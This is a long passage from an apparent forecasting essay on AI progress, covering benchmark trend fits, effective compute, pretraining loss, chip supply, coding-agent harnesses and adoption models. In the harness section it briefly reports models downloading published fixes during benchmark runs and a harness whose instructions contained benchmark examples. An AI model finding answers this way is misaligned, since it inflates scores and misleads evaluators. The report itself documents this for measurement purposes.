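The exception was WeirdML V2, which a single straight line predicted best. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

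The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated their training, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one development than to independent confirmations. Hindsight may also have helped the winning curve. Testing on later models penalises a curve that merely fits the past, but it does not remove the advantage of knowing, by April 2026, that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

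Still, this is much better evidence than the in-sample errors, and it contradicts the claim that growth on these measures was already slowing. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues largely agree about the past, since both attribute the recent gains to reasoning models. But Ge and colleagues extended the reasoning trend with a ceiling, while Epoch AI's best-performing model continues it as a straight line.

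Epoch AI's test can't settle that disagreement because none of the eight curves it tested has a ceiling. A logistic curve with a distant midpoint might have predicted the data just as well. The straight-line trend for reasoning models was also based on less than two years of data and could flatten later.

A new bend would take months to become visible. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 to 7 months, the horizon after six months would be 1.8 times its starting length instead of 3.2 times. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and the two paths would take more than seven months to differ by that much. Results from several models on the same tasks could reveal the change sooner, because errors in the task lengths would affect all the models similarly. Even so, a slowdown that began in the autumn of 2026 could easily have gone unnoticed in METR's November results.

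## Compute supply and algorithmic progress

AI has improved both because developers bought more chips and because they found better training methods. The share each contributed affects how long the trend can last. If most of the improvement came from buying chips, progress would slow when money, factories or electricity ran short, whereas better training methods could sustain it for a while on the chips developers already own.

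### Effective compute

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations its developer spends on training it. Algorithmic efficiency describes how much the developer gets out of each operation, compared with a base year. Better network designs, training procedures and data all raise it. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

E = A · F

Effective compute is physical compute, F, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. If A rises from 1 to 6, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations performs as well as one that would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ with the old methods. The logarithms of the two growth factors add, so we can calculate each factor's share of the total growth. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and efficiency accounts for ln 6/ln 24, or 56%, of the growth.

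Nobody can observe A directly. One way to estimate it is to train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. The other way is statistical. Epoch AI combines scores on its capability index with data on training compute, then estimates how much of the improvement came from each source. In its simplest form, such an analysis fits:

score = a · log₁₀ F + b · t + constant

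Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and a year of better methods raises it by 8 points with compute held fixed. Getting the same 8 points from compute alone would take 10^(8/10), or about 6.3, times as much. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the real figure is about sixfold per year.

Outsiders usually have to estimate F because developers rarely publish it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, their estimates of yearly progress would still be right. But if they overestimated the newest models most, they attributed to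 compute some gains that came from better methods, so the sixfold estimate is probably too low.

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress. With algorithmic efficiency growing sixfold per year, those shares would mean that training compute grew between 1.6-fold and 3.3-fold per year.

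### Where the efficiency gains come from

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly measured the efficiency gains from better data and better model-building methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly known method for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

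The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they amount to a roughly 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold per year. Sixfold annual gains would have compounded to about 47,000-fold. Much of the gap probably arises because Patel and Han studied only pretraining and only public methods, and their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶.

Small experiments can miss gains that grow with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws largely on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage increases with compute. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁹ operations, and this ratio grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁶ operations,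 the new design would be 34 times as efficient. A then has no single value, and a developer without enough compute misses most of the gain.

Some gains also happen only once. In 2022 developers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Everyone who adopted the new rule got better models for the same money, but they can't correct the same mistake again. An average of past efficiency gains therefore includes some that won't recur, and is weak evidence of how many remain.

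Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design matters little. They think its main contribution was making larger amounts of compute usable, because training runs tend to break down as models and chip clusters grow. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which can also learn from mediocre text. If pretraining progress depends on more data, it could stall when developers run out of text, unless AI-written text can make up the shortfall, which Patel and Han didn't test.

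### Pretraining and later training

Loss curves help separate improvements in pretraining from improvements made afterwards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the loss, also called log-perplexity. The model assigns a probability to each fragment of a text it hasn't seen before, based on the fragments that precede it. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

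*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied with the losses of Anthropic's models. The table uses the values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. "Claude 3.6" is the common name for an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

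| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
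| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different texts, so an Anthropic loss of 0.25 isn't better than an OpenAI loss of 0.76. The index scores are a little more comparable, but Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones.

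The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose by about 10 points in eight months. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking models by loss can give the opposite order from ranking them by capability.

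These comparisons don't separate the effects of compute and algorithms. A developer can lower the loss by using more compute or better methods, and reinforcement learning also uses compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much the loss fell for a given increase in compute.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve without better pretraining. It covers 19 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's index score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points per year, so the fixed-loss rate was 52% of the full rate, with a 95%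 confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other material. But the sample was small, with 19 models over 18 months, and restricting it to a single developer could change the figure substantially. Newer models also tend to have lower loss, which makes it hard to separate the effects of loss and release date. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models. Whether it does would be especially uncertain if developers agreed to limit pretraining, because they would then put more effort into everything else.

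The share of gains that come at a fixed loss may also change over time. From GPT-4o to o3, it was nearly all of OpenAI's gain, far more than 52%. More recently, the loss has also fallen quickly.

### A plateau that ended

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote in January 2025 of growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". That was a reasonable description of OpenAI's results at the time, but the wall turned out to be temporary.

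*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An S-curve fitted to pretraining progress in 2025 would probably have put the ceiling just above GPT-4.5.

The reason for the acceleration is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. Once OpenAI solved this, around March 2026, it could apply two years of improvements and a lot of unused compute within a few months. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects catching up and won't last.

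The losses of Anthropic's models offer some support for this explanation. They fell by about 0.020 per year between March 2023 and April 2026, then about twice as fast until the unreleased model in November. Even that change is exaggerated, because it compares an unreleased model with released ones. An industry-wide breakthrough in pretraining should have produced more similar jumps at the two companies.

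Part of the acceleration could also come from how it was measured. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own codebase, and newer models train more on code. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with GPT-4. That change came too early to explain a bend in 2026, and Ivanov's results suggest that the focus on code doesn't matter much, at least for open-weight models.

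Capabilities have accelerated much less than the loss, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed once at each of the two leading companies, at OpenAI in 2024 with reasoning models and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company led the industry after its acceleration, so the chart of the best models can make it look as if the whole field sped up twice. The later acceleration may simply be the result of Anthropic adopting reinforcement learning after a delay.

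### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Estimates of chip supply use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a common unit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power. At the growth rate Emberson found, 3.3-fold per year, the total would reach about 50 million by January 2027.

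Growth in new chips has been 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 2023 rate reflected an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it is a misleading starting rate for a logistic curve. Using it would put additions at 49% of their ceiling, because ln 2.5 is 51% of ln 6. That curve also predicts that growth would have dropped to 1.3-fold per year within another twelve months, which did not happen.

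Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in quantity. Individual suppliers can grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Their combined computing power doubled because each chip was also more powerful.

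The largest data centres are growing at a similar pace to the total supply of compute. The largest one had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. AI's electricity use is also rising, and by July 2026 it had reached tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

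Money may become the tightest limit. The same page shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing spending faster than income, these companies have to borrow, sell assets or raise money from investors.

Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.5 trillion per year, roughly 8% of the current output of the US economy. Spending could conceivably get that high if AI revenue grew just as fast, but it can't keep quadrupling for much longer than those three years. This constraint is a better reason to expect growth to slow than any fitted curve, though it doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

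Long lead times make the near future of compute supply easier to predict than its ceiling. Nvidia has announced Rubin Ultra NVL576, a system that links hundreds of chips, for 2027. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects customers to install only a fraction of the eventual total by 2028 and most of it in 2029. A company short of these systems in 2028 can't fix the shortage by ordering more that year. A fall in orders might also take a year or two to slow the growth of installed compute.

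### When a shortage looks like a plateau

A single training run uses a small share of the world's compute. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, the largest data centre of June 2025 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. All the chips in the world in January 2026 could have done it in under five hours.

Kaplan reports modest training runs but calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The two are consistent because developers also need chips for experiments, generating training data, reinforcement learning, serving customers and, increasingly, running their own AI agents. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

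In the next table, a company doubles its compute every year while the compute its customers want triples. The company always serves customers first.

| Year | Total compute | Wanted by customers | Left for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,080 | 0 |

Research compute falls by half in year 2, although total compute still doubles. The company's models would probably improve more slowly, and an outsider could easily mistake the slowdown for a limit of the technology. In year 3 the company also has to turn customers away, so use grows more slowly than demand.

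If the company reserved 60% of its compute for research and training instead, its models could keep improving, but customers would run into the shortage in the first year, when they would want 120 units and get 80. Use would then double every year instead of tripling, which on a chart would look like fading interest in AI.

Prices and waiting times help distinguish a chip shortage from a real plateau in adoption. An AI company whose customers are losing interest has idle chips and a reason to cut prices, while one that is short of chips can raise prices or limit how much each customer uses. Sevilla's finding that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply points to a shortage in late 2026.

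A compute shortage can also delay the release of models that a company can already train, because larger models take more compute to run. Nesov thinks OpenAI will need systems like NVL576 before it can offer flagship models of the next size to all its users. Until then, a chart of public models would understate what its researchers can build.

Outsiders could recognise these situations more easily if developers reported how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track.

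### Capability if compute growth slows

If algorithmic progress also needs compute, a compute slowdown slows the growth of both factors in E = A · F. Otherwise, algorithmic efficiency can keep improving sixfold per year while physical compute grows more slowly.

Economists have a standard model for research that gets harder as it advances. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of efficiency as:

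g_A = c · R^λ / A^φ

R is the compute available for research, and c, λ and φ are positive constants. The denominator grows as A rises, because developers find the easier improvements first. For g_A to stay constant, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^φ, which means:

g_A = (λ/φ) · g_R

In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If research and training compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/φ) · g, so halving g halves that rate.

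*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, examines how slower compute growth could delay increases in METR's time horizon. It uses OpenAI's own projections, in which the company's compute grows more slowly than in the past. In one scenario, models reach a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies.

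The next table shows how much the results depend on the assumption. In the starting case, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, efficiency grows sixfold per year and compute grows 3.3-fold per year. Compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold per year. The calculation also requires assuming that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute.

| Scenario | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon in two years |
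|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 months | 102-fold |
| Slowdown, efficiency unaffected | 4.9 months | 30-fold |
| Slowdown, efficiency slows in proportion | 10.6 months | 5-fold |

The last row exaggerates the early effect. Efficiency gains would take time to slow down, because researchers could still run valuable experiments on the chips they had.

Algorithmic progress probably needs at least some compute, because researchers have to try out new methods, and they can't fully test a method that works best at large scale without training large models. In gw's account of OpenAI, two years of research had little visible effect on pretraining until the company managed to scale it up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need compute.

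The claim that progress is strictly proportional to compute is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, just after growth in new chips had fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold per year. If progress simply followed compute, it should have slowed. The timing doesn't refute the claim, because developers may still have been putting the chips from the 2023 surge to use, but reinforcement learning clearly mattered as well. Patel and Han's experiments also suggest that researchers can find some valuable improvements, especially in data, with very little compute.

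We can't tell from the historical record how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute, because compute, research staff and spending all grew rapidly together, and any of them could explain the steady gains in efficiency. A long slowdown in compute growth while research staff kept growing would be a much better test. The result would be harder to interpret if AI were doing more of the research, because AI could make each experiment more productive but also use chips that would otherwise run experiments. A later section covers models of this.

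## Tools built around the model

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, so part of any rise in the capability curve may come from better tooling.

### How a harness carries out one task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that would handle this in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools and the programmer's request. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to run the failing test. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, runs it and adds the output to the conversation. It sends the conversation back to the model, which has no other memory of the earlier steps.

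Long tasks produce more text than the model can read at once. This harness first replaces bulky old outputs with short stubs and, if that isn't enough, has the model summarise the oldest steps. After each edit to a Python file, the harness checks for obvious errors and reports them. A failed command returns an error message so the model can try something else. If the model keeps repeating the same call, the harness reminds it. The loop ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit. In a benchmark, a separate program then tests the repair.

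Small differences in this loop can change the score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in three harnesses on 445 programming tasks, and it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. When a reply hit a length limit, Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. On a leaderboard that listed only the model's name, these would count as the model's failures.

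### Computation as a third factor

A harness can also raise a score by having the model do more work. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better in their developers' own harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The models also made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their developers' harnesses, so the gain might come from the extra work rather than better design.

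More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 test runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and harness differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

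Some tools raise a model's score without improving its ability because they let it find the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. Kapoor and colleagues found a harness whose instructions contained examples from the benchmark.

### Separating the model from the harness

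The cleanest experiment for separating the model's contribution from the harness's runs every model in every harness, on the same tasks and with the same budget per task. It repeats each combination to show how much scores vary by chance. Public records rarely include old models in new harnesses or new models in old ones. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurveShift* that newer models almost always run in newer harnesses, so METR's data can't show how much each contributed.

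The next table gives invented results for such an experiment.

| | Old harness | New harness | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| New model | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Model effect | +20 points | +12 points | |

A public leaderboard would probably show only the 40% and the 64%. How the 24-point gain divides between the model and the harness depends on which is upgraded first. Upgrading the harness first gives 12 points to each, while upgrading the model first gives 20 to the model and 4 to the harness. Averaging the two orders gives 16 points for the model and 8 for the harness.

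The interaction is the harness effect for the new model minus the effect for the old one, here 4 − 12 = −8 points. A negative interaction means that the better model gains less from the new harness than the old one does.

A negative interaction can appear just because percentage scores flatten near 100%. A harness that raises a score from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, but the same multiplier raises a score of 90% only to 93%. In the table, the new harness multiplies the odds by about 1.6 for the old model and 1.2 for the new one, so the interaction is still negative when measured in odds.

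Some old models can't run in a modern harness. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that you can test GPT-2 on a very short task by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, but this doesn't work for much longer tasks.

Another approach is to test models without a harness. Meng and colleagues studied 66 models on 1,055 programming-contest problems that models answer directly. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hardest problems, more than the 18% predicted from their results on easier problems. Harnesses can't explain this gain. However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which also provides no outside tools.

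### What the experiments found

*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes how to divide the variation in a grid of scores among models, harnesses, their interaction and repeated runs. The model's share comes from differences between the models' average scores, and the harness's share from differences between the harnesses' averages. The interaction is the variation left after removing those two shares and the random variation between repeated runs.

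The table applies this method to the average scores in two published grids, one from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and one from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The last column combines interaction and chance because averages alone don't separate the two.

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
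| Zhang and colleagues: 3 models, 3 harnesses, 100 tasks | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Yao and colleagues: 10 models, 7 harnesses, 274 tasks | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The same without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |

The results differ so much mainly because the researchers chose different things to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models close together on a leaderboard and built harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. Yao and colleagues compared existing harnesses and a wider range of models. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, accounts for much of the interaction they found between model and harness, because it scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness but only 25.9 in Goose.

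A larger study also found that models mattered more than harnesses. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models of very different strength on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. But each model ran in only two harnesses, so the study didn't test every combination.

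Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. Their results support this when a bare harness is compared with an elaborate one. They also report that the models' ranking changed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but each change depended on a gap of 2.5 points or less, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks run twice.

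Liu and Han measured chance directly. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose result changed was:

- 13% when they repeated the same run
- 13% when they changed the harness
- 26% when they changed the model

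They also tested four of the models on the other 445 tasks they could score. Allowing for statistical error, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were at most 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Costs sometimes varied much more than scores. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

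These results are a reason to be cautious about harness comparisons without repeated runs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concludes that changing the harness changes which tasks a model can solve, but Liu and Han found that repeating a run changes the list of solved tasks about as much. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* has more convincing evidence that harnesses change how models work. When agents had to reproduce published research, those in OpenAI's Codex harness repaired the original code directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in another harness.

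Leaderboards often show larger effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that the same model's scores differed between harnesses by much more than the usual standard errors. Zhang and colleagues cite an automatic redesign of the harness that raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. A harness tuned this way may help less on other work. A low score can also come from a poor connection between harness and benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

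### Early estimates of the gain from tools

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They sorted these "post-training enhancements" into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (another word for harnesses), ways of choosing among several answers, and data generation.

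One study compared enhancements to AI models by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

These figures don't give a growth rate for tools, because Davidson and colleagues collected them from other studies and each enhancement helped on different tasks. The gains also can't simply be multiplied, because if two techniques correct the same mistakes, the second adds little. Some of the techniques have since become part of model training, so counting them as tool progress today would count them twice.

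### Whether tooling has its own ceiling

If the model stays the same, better harnesses should eventually stop helping, because some tasks need knowledge or reasoning that the model can't supply. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for improvement over time by giving one model the same 50 tasks twice in each of 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness.

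The model solved 30.5% of tasks on average across releases, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases had the best result, 39%. The tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The tooling appears to have reached the top of its S-curve, although a test of 50 tasks could miss a small gain, and the developers may have been working on features that bug-repair tasks don't test.

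Results on a harder benchmark also show signs of diminishing returns. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent and tested the result on ProgramBench, where a model has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The score of Qwen3.7-Max rose from 42.9 to 50.3. OpenCode and Claude Code, which are much larger products, raised it only one or two points further, to 51.7 and 52.3.

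Prompt tokens rose by only 16%, so the gain didn't come mainly from reading more text. The most useful addition was a set of helper agents for jobs such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Compressing the conversation lowered the score by 4.9 points when it was the only addition, probably because it removed details the model needed later.

A ceiling measured with one model may not apply to the next. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. In the coupled equations described earlier, this would be one curve raising another's ceiling. Tools can also keep improving after scores level off, by doing the same work at lower cost.

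### Whether stronger models absorb their tools

Developers now train models to do some things that the harness once handled. For example, users used to get better answers by telling a model to reason step by step, and developers then trained reasoning models to do this without being told. If training keeps replacing tools in this way, harnesses should matter less as models improve.

Bug repair mostly fits this prediction. Hu and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified results and found that the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain in log odds also fell, from 0.57 to 0.25, so the drop isn't explained by scores having less room to rise as they near 100%. In their own tests on 300 harder repair tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest, a change small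 enough to be due to chance.

Other evidence also suggests that tools affect stronger models' scores less. On *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests larger software upgrades, Claude Opus 4.6's scores in two harnesses differed by 0.9 points, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. Fan and colleagues found that an explicit planning tool helped weaker models solve more tasks but mainly reduced costs for stronger ones. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and its result on the 45 hardest tasks was within one task of its results in the current release.

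The opposing view is that models have abilities that existing tools don't bring out. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance from a model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best harness, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which had no harness, on all four. Some of the gain may come from ability that GPT-5.4-mini already had, but stronger models had also written part of the reasoning into the harness as fixed code.

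Evidence from strong models is more relevant to the dispute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that, of the Claude models tested, Opus was the most sensitive to the harness on a harder set of questions that require tools. On ProgramBench, the newest models also gained the most from a complex harness. Yao and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, but the highest scorer, GPT-5.6 Sol, still varied by 9 points in the share of tasks it completed in full.

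Zhang and colleagues argue that better models can't make harnesses unnecessary, because the harness controls what information the model gets, including feedback on its mistakes. They are right, but a simple harness may be enough. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code.

The data favour the absorption explanation for bug repair and the unused-ability explanation for newer, more open-ended tasks. Both can be true if developers train models on whatever work has become common. Hu and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why models now need less help with bug repair. A harness's advantage on today's open-ended tasks could then shrink too, while even harder tasks create a need for new tools.

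Training can't supply some things a model needs, such as access to a company's records, so tools that provide them could remain important at work even if all harnesses scored the same on benchmarks.

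## Measuring and extrapolating adoption

The share of people or firms that use AI may level off well below 100%. Estimates of today's share vary widely with the wording of survey questions.

### The Bass model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published the standard equation for the spread of a new product in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the many models that descend from it:

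dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so it is the position on the curve. The share yet to adopt is 1 − F, and this group adopts at the rate p + qF.

That rate is the sum of p and qF. Here p is a rate, not a position, and measures how often people adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The qF part comes from people copying existing users, so it grows as the product spreads. The equation becomes Verhulst's logistic equation when p = 0. If q = 0 instead, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so there is no S-curve.

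The table shows an example with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 per year.

| Year | Share of eventual adopters | Share of new adoptions that don't depend on copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 46% |
| 4 | 17% | 23% |
| 6 | 35% | 12% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% |
| 10 | 76% | 6% |

The two forces are equal when F = p/q, which is 5% here. The rate of new adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 7.1 years, when total adoption has reached 47.5% of the ceiling.

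Since p matters mostly at the start, it is hard to estimate from a record that begins later. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both models to home solar installations from June 2016 onward. The estimate of p was consistent with zero, and the two curves fitted equally well. The logistic curve therefore did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters, with 816.9 against 821.5 (lower is better).

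The basic Bass model keeps the number of eventual adopters, m, constant, along with p and q, so a product that improves every few months gets the same curve as one that stays the same. Bass later added the effect of price by multiplying the adoption rate by a factor that depends on price changes. In that version, a price cut makes people buy sooner but doesn't add anyone to the market. This is a serious limitation for AI, since better models and lower prices probably attract people who would otherwise never have used it.

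The model also counts people who have ever adopted, whereas AI companies usually report active users, who can leave. One extension that Langrené and colleagues describe subtracts a term for people who stop:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

If p is negligible, F now levels off at 1 − μ/q instead of 1. With q = 1.5 and μ = 0.3, the ceiling is 80% of the market. If the developer improves the product and halves the rate at which people leave, the ceiling rises to 90%, although the number of potential users hasn't changed.

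### Fitting a curve to ChatGPT's weekly users

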